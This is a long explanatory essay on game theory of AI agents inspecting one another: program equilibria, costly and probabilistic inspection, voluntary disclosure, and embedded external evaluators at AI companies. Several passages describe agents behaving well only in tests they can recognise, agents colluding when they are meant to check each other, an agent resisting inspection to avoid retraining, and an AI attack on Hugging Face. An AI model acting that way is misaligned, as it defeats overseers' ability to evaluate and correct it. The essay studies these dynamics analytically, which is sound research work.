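Suppose A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma, and inspection tells each of them only which developer built the other's program. B's developer makes two versions, one that cooperates and one that defects. A's program receives the same information whichever version B submits, so it acts the same way. If A's program cooperates, B can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by submitting the defecting version. If A can make the same switch, mutual cooperation isn't stable.

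B's switch is an undetectable deviation, a change in a program's behaviour that does not alter what its inspector sees. A player "has undetectable deviations" if, for any program it might submit, anything that program might learn about the opponent, and any action the player might want, another program looks the same to the inspector and takes that action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, program equilibria produce only outcomes that were already equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

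The proof starts from any program equilibrium, where player 1 has a best action against what player 2's program is doing. Some program takes that action and looks the same to player 2 as player 1's current program, so player 1 could switch to it without player 2's program reacting. If the switch improved player 1's result, the original pair of programs would not have been an equilibrium, so player 1 must already be doing as well as it can. The same holds for player 2, so their actions form an equilibrium of the ordinary game. The theorem covers equilibria in which each player settles on a single program instead of choosing one at random.

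Inspection can therefore reveal a great deal without changing behaviour. Knowing the size of B's network, its developer and its training data does not help A if a treacherous version of B would share all of them. Testing has the same weakness, because B can submit a program that behaves well in the hundred situations A tests and defects in any other. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests deter such behaviour only if the agent cannot distinguish them from the real interaction.

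The theorem does not promise cooperation when deviations are detectable. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every transparency map.

### Where cooperation begins

In the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, each program receives a list of possible opponents and works out what it would do against each one. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, the caution parameter. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates if that combined probability is 85% and defects if it is 70%.

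The researchers used eight programs. Two always take the same action, and four simulate the opponent against simple test programs and respond to the result. The other two search for proofs. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect.

The programs received either behavioural signals, which gave more probability to candidates that act like the real opponent, or syntactic signals, which gave more to candidates with similar code to the opponent's. The researchers measured transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Narrowing eight equally likely programs to four removes a third of the uncertainty, and narrowing them to two removes two-thirds. At each level of transparency and caution, the researchers calculated the equilibria and simulated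 populications in which the more successful programs became more common.

Cooperation did not increase gradually with transparency. With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. This is roughly the information an inspector gains by narrowing eight candidates to three. The thresholds for full cooperation were as follows:

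| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency. Cooperation needed less syntactic than behavioural information when caution was 0.7 or below, but more when it was 0.8 or 0.9. With less information than cooperation needed, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency in which populations cycled without settling and cooperated about a fifth of the time.

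Some of this sharpness is built into the experiment. Each program switches from defection to cooperation when a probability crosses a fixed value, so a group of eight programs can only change its behaviour in jumps. The exact thresholds also depend on which programs are available. With full transparency, all 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation. Adding two "troll" programs, each of which cooperates with everyone except one particular program, lowered that share to 97.5%.

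The main results also assume that there is no short enough proof that two of the simulating programs will cooperate with DupocBot. DupocBot can cooperate with these programs only if it finds such a proof, and they will cooperate only if its search turns out a certain way. Whether a short enough proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic. If one exists, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. At higher levels of caution, cooperation then appears over some ranges of low transparency, vanishes as transparency rises, and returns as it rises further.

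The programs are tiny compared with a neural network, and the experiment covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it shows that a small improvement in inspection could have a large effect. Duclaux and colleagues treat this partly as a warning, because cooperation between the programs represents collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other. A designer who wanted to prevent collusion might limit what the agents can learn about one another.

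### Watching behaviour instead of reading code

Agents may be able to cooperate without seeing any code. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, two agents about to play the Prisoner's Dilemma first watch a simulation of themselves playing it. If there is only one simulation, both defect, because agents that have just watched it know they are in the real game, where nothing they do can affect the other's choice.

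The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation first, and so on down the chain. The simulating device refuses each request with a small probability, say 1%, so that the chain does not run forever. An agent then cannot tell whether it is real or simulated, however many simulations it has watched.

Suppose both agents cooperate unless some simulation has shown a defection. At any point, an agent has a 1% chance of being real. If it is real, it gets 3 instead of 2 by defecting. If it is simulated, the agents above it see the defection and defect too, so the real agent gets 0 instead of 2. On average, defecting therefore gains 0.01 and loses 1.98. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable as long as the chance of refusal is below two-thirds.

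The paper proves that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to playing the same game repeatedly, with the deepest simulation as the first round. The arrangement therefore allows the same wide range of outcomes as repeated play, including unfair ones. For example, one agent could force the other to accept being cheated whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. The method also fails if the agents can tell a simulation from the real game.

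### When one side pays to look

Mutual inspection may be unavailable, or one side may have to pay for it. In Kovařík and colleagues' example of Alice's savings, an inspection costs Alice $7,000. In the good equilibrium, she inspects five times in six and Bobble cheats 7% of the time.

These figures follow because each side must leave the other with no reason to change. Let d be the probability that Bobble cheats. Alice gains 25 if she trusts an honest AI and loses 100 if she trusts a dishonest one, so without inspecting she averages 25(1 − d) − 100d. If she inspects, she avoids the theft but always pays 7 for the inspection, so she averages 25(1 − d) − 7. These averages are equal when 100d = 7, so d is 7%. Bobble gets 25 by being honest and 150 by cheating if Alice doesn't inspect. Honesty and cheating give Bobble the same average if Alice trusts blindly one time in six. On average, Alice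 then gains 25 × 0.93 − 7 = 16.25 and Bobble gains 25.

The same calculation shows what happens at other prices:

| Cost of inspection | Bobble cheats | Alice inspects | Alice's gain | Bobble's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5 times in 6 | 23.75 | 25 |
| 7 | 7% | 5 times in 6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 15 | 15% | 5 times in 6 | 6.25 | 25 |
| More than 20 | – | Never | 0 | 0 |

Cheaper inspection makes Bobble more honest, because Alice would stop trusting blindly if an inspection cost less than the theft it was likely to prevent. It does not lead Alice to inspect more often. Kovařík and colleagues prove a similar result for games in general. As the price changes, the inspector's strategy stays the same between certain breakpoints, while the inspected party's changes in proportion to the price. They also prove that if a lack of trust in the inspected party is the only obstacle to cooperation,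 sufficiently cheap inspection creates an equilibrium better for both sides. This result requires that when several responses are equally good for the inspector, the other party is also indifferent between them.

### When the inspector can read only the odds

In this example, inspection reveals exactly what the AI will do, including the result of any random choice. If the AI instead based its decision on randomness the inspector cannot predict, inspection would reveal only the probability of each action. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* shows that this can destroy the benefit of inspection.

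In the paper's example, Alice can lend money to Bob, who sends a robot to act for him. If she trusts the robot and it cooperates, both gain 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. She can pay 2 to inspect the robot, but she learns only how likely it is to cooperate.

Suppose Bob plans to send a robot that always cooperates. He could replace it with one that cooperates 99% of the time, and Alice would still trust it after an inspection because she would gain 18.8 on average. If Bob lowers the rate to 85%, her average gain from trusting the robot is 2, which just covers the cost of the inspection. He can go lower still, because Alice cannot recover what she paid for the inspection and will trust the robot as long as this is no worse than walking away. The limit is 100/120, or about 83.3%, where her average gain from trust is zero.

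But then inspection leaves Alice 2 worse off, so she doesn't inspect. Without the threat of inspection, Bob does best by sending a robot that always defects. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both get nothing. Reducing the loss from inspection does not solve the problem, as long as inspecting still leaves Alice worse off.

Alice can do better if she has the option of trusting the robot only partly. She might, for instance, register her business in a country with higher taxes but safer banks. The robot cannot tell which choice she has made. With Alice's result first in each cell, the game is now:

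| | Robot cooperates | Robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| Full trust | 20, 20 | −100, 100 |
| Partial trust | 10, 10 | −25, 25 |
| No deal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the robot cooperates with probability p, full trust is at least as good for Alice as partial trust when 20p − 100(1 − p) is at least 10p − 25(1 − p), which means p must be at least 75/85, or about 88.2%. Bob now has a reason to stop at that rate, where he gains about 29.4 if Alice trusts the robot fully but only about 11.8 if she trusts it partly. Alice gains about 5.9 from full trust, which is more than she gives up to inspect.

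In the resulting equilibrium, Bob usually sends the 88.2% robot, but 8% of the time he sends one that always defects. Alice inspects about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without inspecting. She gains about 3.4 on average and Bob about 17.2. This equilibrium holds only while inspecting reduces Alice's payoff by less than about 4.8. If Alice could read the robot's exact action, cooperation would be possible in the original game, which has no partial-trust option, even if inspecting reduced her payoff by up to about 16.7.

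Partial trust helps because it offers Alice a better ratio of gain to risk. She risks 25 to gain 10, whereas with full trust she risks 100 to gain 20. Risking 50 to gain 10 would not help, because that is the same ratio as full trust. The robot must also act without knowing Alice's choice. The paper proves that if the inspected party sees the inspector's choice before acting, reading only the odds cannot create an equilibrium better for both sides, at least when the inspected party must choose responses that waste nothing.

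### When inspection hurts

Inspection can benefit one party at the other's expense. Suppose two players each pick a number, and the inspected player pays the inspector 1 if the numbers match and receives 1 if they don't. An inspector who can read the other player's choice before picking can match it and win.

More surprisingly, the ability to inspect can hurt the inspector. Kovařík and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, in which the inspector's result comes first:

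| | Inspected party plays left | Inspected party plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Inspector plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without inspection, the inspected party does better by playing left whatever the inspector does. The inspector therefore plays down and gets 2, while the inspected party gets 1. If the inspector reads the inspected party's choice first, the inspected party can play right, knowing that the inspector will respond by playing up. The inspector then gets 1 and the inspected party gets 2. When inspection is voluntary, the equilibrium that is better for the inspector still exists, but the option to inspect has given the inspected party a way to commit itself. The same happens in Chicken, where a driver gains by letting the other driver see that the steering wheel is gone.

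In other cases inspection harms both parties because their cooperation depends on privacy. Suppose one player invites another to join a startup that will earn each of them 100. The second player keeps the profit in an account with a four-letter password. The first could end up with 200 by guessing the password, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess leads to prison. Without inspection, the first player leaves the account alone and both keep their 100.

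If inspecting the second player costs the first less than 100, the first player gains by reading the password and stealing the money. The second player foresees this and refuses to join the startup. Both would prefer inspection to be too expensive to use.

Less detailed inspection would solve this problem. If the first player could read only probabilities, the second could choose a password at random and keep it secret. The 2024 paper proves that in some games, reading probabilities allows an outcome that is better for both sides, while reading exact actions does not. Deeper inspection prevents a dishonest agent from excusing a betrayal as bad luck, but it also exposes anything an agent protects with a random choice.

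Making inspection easier isn't always better either. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which both sides can gain only if inspection takes some effort, but not too much. The game is unfair to the first player if that player never inspects, and unfair to the second if the first always does. In general, it is computationally hard to work out whether inspection will help, so theorists have mostly identified particular kinds of game in which its effect is predictable.

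### Strategies written in plain language

An inspector may see a description of another agent's policy instead of its code or its odds. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) tested how such policies perform when each can respond to the text of the others. The study adapts a standard economics experiment in which one player, the dictator, divides a sum of money and the recipient has no say.

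Glass used nine strategies, each a short document in plain English. In every round, the dictator could share 60 equally or keep it all. Claude Opus 4.6, acting as judge, read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Each strategy played dictator to all nine, including itself, for 81 decisions in total.

Glass assumed that extra money is worth less to a player the more they have, and scored an amount v as the natural logarithm of 1 + v. Sharing gives each player a score of 3.43, while taking everything gives the dictator 4.11 and the recipient 0. Sharing therefore lowers the dictator's score by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about five times as much.

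| Strategy | When it shares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | If the recipient would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | With cooperators, but not with those who share too freely | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | If the recipient would share with someone who always shares | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | With strategies that reciprocate | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | With strategies that seem kind or cooperative | 55.6 |
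| Universalizability | If copies of the recipient would share with each other | 55.6 |
| Intelligence | With strategies that respond to the recipient in a complex way | 52.9 |
| Generous | Always | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Never | 40.4 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Of the nine strategies, only the top three were undominated. For each of the others, some rival did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one.

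The result did not depend much on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 79 of the 81 decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 78. The disagreements were over borderline questions, such as whether a strategy was too generous to those who take. Source code has proved harder to use. Glass notes that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played at random.

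The judge's own leanings mattered in one case, when Mirror met a copy of itself. Each copy shares if the other would share, so mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the text equally well. The judge chose sharing, reasoning that reciprocal strategies are cooperative in spirit.

Agents that can read each other and want to cooperate may also clash over how to treat others. The Cooperation coalition strategy takes from Generous because Generous shares even with Selfish, which makes selfishness more profitable. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. The two strategies therefore take from each other, although both share with ordinary cooperators and punish Selfish. Glass also modelled populations in which successful strategies spread. Under strong selection, about 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended up with Cooperation coalition and no Generous agents, and the rest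 with Chivalry protecting Generous. Both outcomes were almost fully cooperative.

The cooperative results hold as long as half the money is worth more than half as much as all of it. If it is worth less, both players do worse when both share than when both take, and Selfish takes over. If each unit of money is equally valuable, neither side has the advantage. Conclusions about AI systems would therefore depend on whether each additional unit of resources is less useful to them than the last.

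Everyone playing Selfish is also an equilibrium, since no strategy does better against opponents that always take. No player in Glass's tournament could publish one strategy and follow another, because the judge carries out each document as written.

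## Whether AI agents would agree to be inspected

The strategies in Glass's tournament were public from the start. Outside such experiments, an AI agent or its owner can usually refuse inspection, and an agent with bad intentions has a reason to. But refusal may not protect it, because others will wonder what it is hiding. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how this suspicion can lead nearly everyone to disclose voluntarily, a process economists call unraveling.

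### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose many AI agents offer the same service, and their quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Partners pay each agent an amount equal to their estimate of its quality. An agent can let partners inspect it for free or refuse, but it cannot fake the result.

If every agent refuses, partners pay each of them 50, the average. Every agent above 50 then gains by disclosing, and an agent of quality 80 gains 30. Once these agents have disclosed, the silent ones range from 0 to 50, so partners pay them only 25. Now the agents between 25 and 50 do better by disclosing, and the payment to silent agents falls to 12.5. After two more rounds it is about 3, and in the end only an agent of quality 0 has nothing to gain from disclosure. Agents that foresee this will disclose at once.

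The process stops earlier if disclosure has a cost. Suppose each inspection costs the agent 10, in computing time or lost secrets. If all agents below 20 stay silent, partners pay each silent agent 10, the group's average quality. An agent of quality 20 would also get 20 − 10 = 10 by disclosing, so only agents above 20 gain from disclosure. The cut-off in this example is always twice the cost, so nobody discloses if inspection costs more than 50.

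The agents as a group lose from this, because partners pay 50 per agent on average whether or not anyone discloses, but four agents in five now bear the cost of inspection. Every agent below 60 would have been better off if inspection had been impossible. The example leaves out what partners gain by knowing whom they are dealing with. Between AI powers, those gains could include avoiding a war.

### Other reasons to stay silent

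Some agents may be unable to disclose their quality, a possibility that Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose inspection is free again, but a quarter of the agents, of every quality, run on software that nobody can read. Partners cannot tell these agents from the ones that refuse inspection, so readable agents of quality below 33 can hide among them. Those readable agents average about 17, the unreadable agents average 50, and the two groups are equally large, so partners pay 33 to any agent that does not disclose. A readable agent of quality 30 would lose by disclosing, because partners would then pay it only 30.

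Disclosure can also fail when everyone can disclose and inspection itself takes no resources. In the earlier example of a country with a weak point, a strong B keeps inspectors out because they would learn where to attack it. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that unraveling fails there because A can no longer take refusal as proof of weakness. Their conditional disclosure is meant for such cases.

An agent may also have several audiences that want different things. Suppose agents differ in toughness, again from 0 to 100. A rival makes concessions worth as much as the toughness it believes the agent to have. A trading partner prefers gentle agents and pays 100 minus the toughness it believes the agent to have. If both audiences see the inspection result, the agent collects 100 in total, however tough it is. It also collects 100 if it stays silent, so no agent gains by disclosing and unraveling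 never starts. If the trading partner's business is worth only half as much, tough agents do gain by disclosing, but less than they would with the rival alone. A disclosure cost of 10 then keeps agents below 40 silent, instead of only those below 20. Showing the result to the rival in private would avoid this problem, provided the rival could not pass it on.

Finally, partners may not infer that an agent that refuses inspection has something to hide. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this kind of inference in a laboratory game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more from high guesses and the second from accurate ones. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1. In practice, players revealed high numbers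 and withheld low ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. The players who withheld their numbers had predicted the guesses accurately on average, so hiding a low number was a sensible response to a trusting partner.

Film studios seem to benefit from the same trust. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo studied 1,303 films in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) and found that those withheld from critics before release earned roughly 10–30% more than comparable films that critics could review. Studios choose which films to withhold, so other differences between the films may explain part of the gap.

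The worst agents stay silent even if only a few partners are trusting. If one partner in five always assumes a silent agent is worth 50, agents worth less than about 17 stay silent, and the trusting partners value them at 50 when they are worth about 8 on average.

### When refusal would look like guilt

AI systems might behave more as the theory predicts than these people did. Working out what silence implies takes only a few steps of reasoning, and a system that makes thousands of deals would get the repeated feedback that most filmgoers lack.

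Their suspicion should depend on how many agents are able to disclose. The following figures extend the example in which a quarter could not:

| Agents that nobody can inspect | Payment for silence | Share of silent agents that could have disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 25% | 33 | 50% |
| 10% | 24 | 68% |
| 1% | 9 | 90% |

Refusing inspection looks worse as inspection becomes more common, even if the agent that refuses has not changed. Refusal reveals little at present because no one can read a large neural network well enough to predict how it would act in a crisis. If interpretability improved until nearly every system could let others inspect it, most of the systems that remained uninspected would be ones that had chosen to refuse.

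Good agents that nobody can read lose the most. An unreadable agent of quality 80 receives 33 when a quarter of agents are unreadable, and only 9 when 1% are. It would gain up to 47 in the first case, and 71 in the second, by becoming readable. As the best unreadable agents become readable, partners expect even less of the rest. This puts pressure on developers to build readable systems, even if they have nothing to hide in their present ones. A developer that does have something to hide has the opposite incentive, because an opaque design gives it an excuse for not being inspected. Partners would then have to consider whether the opacity was deliberate.

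AI agents might not become readable in time to avoid conflict. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* lists early strategic pressures among the reasons why AGIs (AI systems with very broad abilities) might fight even if they could redesign themselves to be readable.

Other agents can also learn from what an agent refuses to show. An AI power has an ordinary reason to withhold its complete weights, since a rival could search them for weaknesses. But if it could easily prove that its program will not strike first, and the proof revealed nothing else, a refusal would be much harder to explain innocently.

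### Whether consent is voluntary

In the example where disclosure lowers an agent's payoff by 10, an agent of quality 30 would receive 50 if inspection were impossible. Once the others have disclosed, its payoff is 20 if it discloses and 10 if it refuses, so it agrees to inspection and ends up 30 worse off than it would have been without inspection.

Whether this counts as coercion depends on why refusing inspection leaves an agent worse off. A partner that pays 10 to agents that refuse isn't coercing them, because it is paying what such agents are worth on average and would pay the same if its decision could influence nobody. A power that damages a refuser's data centres at its own expense to make it accept inspection is practising extortion. The difference can be less clear in agreements between many agents. In the theorem about conditional disclosure, each agent's device punishes any player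 that does not submit the agreed device, including one that only wants privacy. A plan can hold as long as each player prefers it to punishment, even if some would rather have been left alone.

An agent and its owner may disagree about whether to allow an inspection, and today the owner usually decides. If an inspection shows that an agent has goals its owner did not intend, the owner may retrain it, so the agent has a reason to resist even when the inspection would win the owner a valuable contract. An owner protecting trade secrets might also refuse an inspection that would have earned the agent its partners' trust. Competitive pressure to accept inspection falls mainly on the owner, which loses business by refusing, but the agent may bear the consequences of what inspectors find. An inspection that included the agent's memory could also expose its users, who may never have agreed to be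 inspected.

### Revealing one fact

DiGiovanni and Clifton's model also allows partial disclosure, in which a player narrows down its type without identifying it. The true type must remain among the possibilities.

Suppose the only available test is free and shows whether an agent's quality is at least 60. Agents that pass average 80, and agents that stay silent average 30, so every agent that can pass takes the test. An agent of quality 95 would like to prove more but can't, so its exact quality stays private, and partners cannot treat its silence about the rest as evidence of lower quality.

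This protection disappears if agents can choose what minimum to prove. Partners would treat a proof of "at least 60" as meaning 60, because a better agent would have proved more, and the unraveling would start again. Agents that want limited inspection therefore need a common standard that sets the minimum in advance.

Cryptography may allow an agent to prove that its program has some property without revealing the program. But the property must be defined precisely, and "will not betray its partners" is much harder to define than "refuses any payment above 100". If a property can't be defined precisely, someone may have to inspect the whole program and report only a conclusion.

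### Evaluators inside AI companies

In late 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI began to give outside evaluators such a role. Here people inspect companies without being inspected in return, but the companies face a similar choice about what to reveal and to whom.

The arrangement partly resembles unraveling. In September, Anthropic promised evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded with a similar promise. But there was other pressure, since OpenAI's autonomous systems had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the public was alarmed.

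Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Instead, it lets a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, study the material and publish its conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require certain redactions. Anthropic does not pay METR and cannot veto publication, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

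In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Most of its team thought Anthropic's models were probably improving on clearly defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions and tell readers whether a finding depended on redacted material.

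Even so, the public got a clearer estimate of the acceleration than Anthropic's own publications had given. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company had described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version of the same report and calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Brinsa also points out that although METR controlled its conclusions, Anthropic could decline individual requests for evidence.

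A committee of the UK House of Commons then asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, declined on Anthropic's behalf because the information could help other developers go faster, and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that this reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition before public safety. Byrne treated the refusal as evidence about Anthropic's priorities, although Anthropic's reason would apply whether the hidden evidence was reassuring or alarming. Byrne then asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, which would let the committee check the findings without revealing the methods to competitors that might copy them.

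Redaction had been much less of a problem earlier in the year, when METR studied risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Evidence about misbehaving agents is probably less useful to competitors than evidence about how to speed up research.

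OpenAI's programme started on narrower terms. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

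Apollo's six evaluators have four months, and their agreement with OpenAI covers what readers may infer when something is missing from what Apollo publishes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and describes them as essential to the pilot.

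If a company could remove evidence secretly, readers could not tell whether a clean result was real or bad findings had been suppressed. Apollo has the right to point out gaps, so readers can learn when the company has refused to disclose something. The company also may not remove findings just because they are unfavourable, so readers have less reason to assume that every gap hides bad results. Both rules depend on the evaluators seeing enough to know what is missing.

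That soon became the point of dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research complained in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, warned that the limits might prevent any definitive finding.

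Some critics doubt that such an intermediary can be independent. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes and that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies. An evaluator that depends on access has a reason not to offend the company that grants it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

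An AI intermediary could avoid the social ties, and it might erase the secrets it had seen. It would still be of little use if the inspected agent could choose the evidence or end the inspection when it went badly. Two agents could reduce this danger by binding themselves to a fixed scope before the intermediary starts work. But each already knows what it has to hide, so an agent that insisted on excluding part of itself would arouse the same suspicion as one that refused inspection.

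## What an agent loses when rivals can read it

An agent with nothing shameful to hide can still have good reasons to refuse inspection, because a rival can use what it learns. Suppose an AI agent is selling a dataset for its owner and will accept any price of 60 or more, and the buyer's agent values the data at 100. If neither can read the other and both bargain equally well, they might settle on 80, and each gains 20. If only the buyer can read the other agent, it sees the seller's minimum, offers 60 and refuses to go higher. The seller cannot tell whether the buyer would pay more, so it accepts and gains nothing.

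Mutual inspection would correct this, because a seller that knew the buyer valued the data at 100 could hold out for 80 again. But it does not protect a seller that was profiting from the buyer's ignorance. Suppose the buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that the seller's floor is 90 and a 20% chance that it is 60. Offering 90 always succeeds and earns the buyer 10, while offering 60 earns 40 one time in five, or 8 on average. The buyer therefore offers 90, and a seller whose floor is 60 gains 30. If the two could read each other and split the difference at 80, that seller would gain only 20.

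The effect of being readable also depends on what the buyer finds. A buyer who sees a floor of 60 learns how low the seller will go under pressure. If the seller's program instead contained a rule rejecting every offer below 80, and the buyer could see that nothing overrides the rule, being readable would help the seller, for the same reason it helps an agent that makes threats.

### Surprise, security and secrets

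An agent can lose a contest because its rival knows what it will do next. Suppose an attacker can strike one of ten sites and the defender can protect only one. An attacker that chooses at random succeeds 90% of the time, but it always fails if the defender can read its choice. If each side can read the other, whichever can change its plan last has the advantage.

The attacker could protect itself by choosing the site with a random number that it generates after the inspection. The defender would then learn only that all ten sites are equally likely. This works for decisions that an agent can put off until just before it acts, but a plan that takes months to prepare will leave traces in the agent's memory and spending long before then. If some sites are worth more than others, choosing at random also means that the attacker must sometimes strike the less valuable ones.

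A readable agent is also an easier target for adversarial inputs, which are messages or data designed to make a system go wrong. Suppose one carefully written message in 10,000 would get an agent to approve a payment it should refuse. A rival that tries ten messages on the live agent has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that works, and its failures may alert the owner. A rival with a copy of the agent can try 50,000 messages in private, which gives it about a 99% chance of finding one, and then send only that one. The owner can run the same search and fix what it finds, so the danger depends on whether owners can fix weaknesses faster than rivals can find them.

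Copying does more lasting damage than a poor bargain, which affects only one deal, because a rival that obtains an agent's full weights can run that agent from then on. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, by Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), describes how fear of copying could undo cooperation. Some methods of training agents to cooperate assume that each agent can see the other's weights. Agents that want to keep their weights private could ask a mediator to vouch for them, but the mediator could take a bribe to report false weights, and no single agent could prove it. The agents might then go back to predicting each other from past behaviour, which works less well, and lose some of the gains from cooperation.

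A cryptographic proof could replace the mediator's assurance without exposing the weights, but it takes a lot of computing power. Sun and colleagues noted in 2023 that such methods could handle networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made those networks run 10 to 20 times slower on ordinary processors.

An agent that has to change its design to become readable faces two further disadvantages. A simpler design may be less capable. If it does ordinary work 5% worse, that loss applies to every task, including work for partners who never inspect it. The redesign also takes time. If two equally capable rivals each improve by 5% a month, and one stops improving for six months to rebuild itself, it ends up about 25% less capable than the other. If both then improve at the old rate, the gap never closes. These percentages are illustrative, because the real losses depend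 on interpretability methods that do not exist yet. The delay matters most in a close race, where a rival could use a temporary lead to win outright.

### A generous program against a cautious one

The most exact evidence about exploitation comes from programs that search for proofs about their opponents. DupocBot defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, while CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that no opponent can exploit DupocBot and that CupodBot never exploits anyone. Both results hold because the programs can prove only true statements. For example, if DupocBot cooperates, it has proved that its opponent will too.

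In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, no matter how long a proof each can look for, and checked the result in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, DupocBot gets 3 and CupodBot loses 1.

Their argument uses a symmetry between the programs:

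1. If one swaps "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot's code, the result is CupodBot.
2. The logic in which the programs search for proofs treats the two words alike. Making the same swap throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
3. It follows that whatever DupocBot does against CupodBot, CupodBot does the opposite against DupocBot. One of them must cooperate while the other defects.
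4. DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, because no opponent can exploit it. So it defects, and CupodBot cooperates.

CupodBot also does badly against other opponents. Two copies of it defect against each other, while two copies of DupocBot cooperate. Each CupodBot looks for a proof of defection, which would become true if both copies found it, whereas each DupocBot looks for a proof of cooperation, which would become true in the same way. Against the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues used, including a copy of itself, CupodBot gets a total payoff of 7. A program that always cooperates also gets 7, and one that always defects gets 6. DupocBot gets 15 or 13, depending on the answer to an unsolved problem in logic.

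CupodBot's loss is weaker evidence against being readable than it first appears. Both programs had each other's complete code, yet nothing could exploit DupocBot. CupodBot lost because it cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The theorem therefore shows a danger in cooperating when an inspection is inconclusive.

That danger probably carries over to advanced AI, even though nobody can yet write such proofs about a large neural network. Inspections of complicated systems will often be inconclusive, and an agent must still decide what to do. If others can see that it trusts partners when inspections are inconclusive, it will attract partners that have made themselves hard to inspect.

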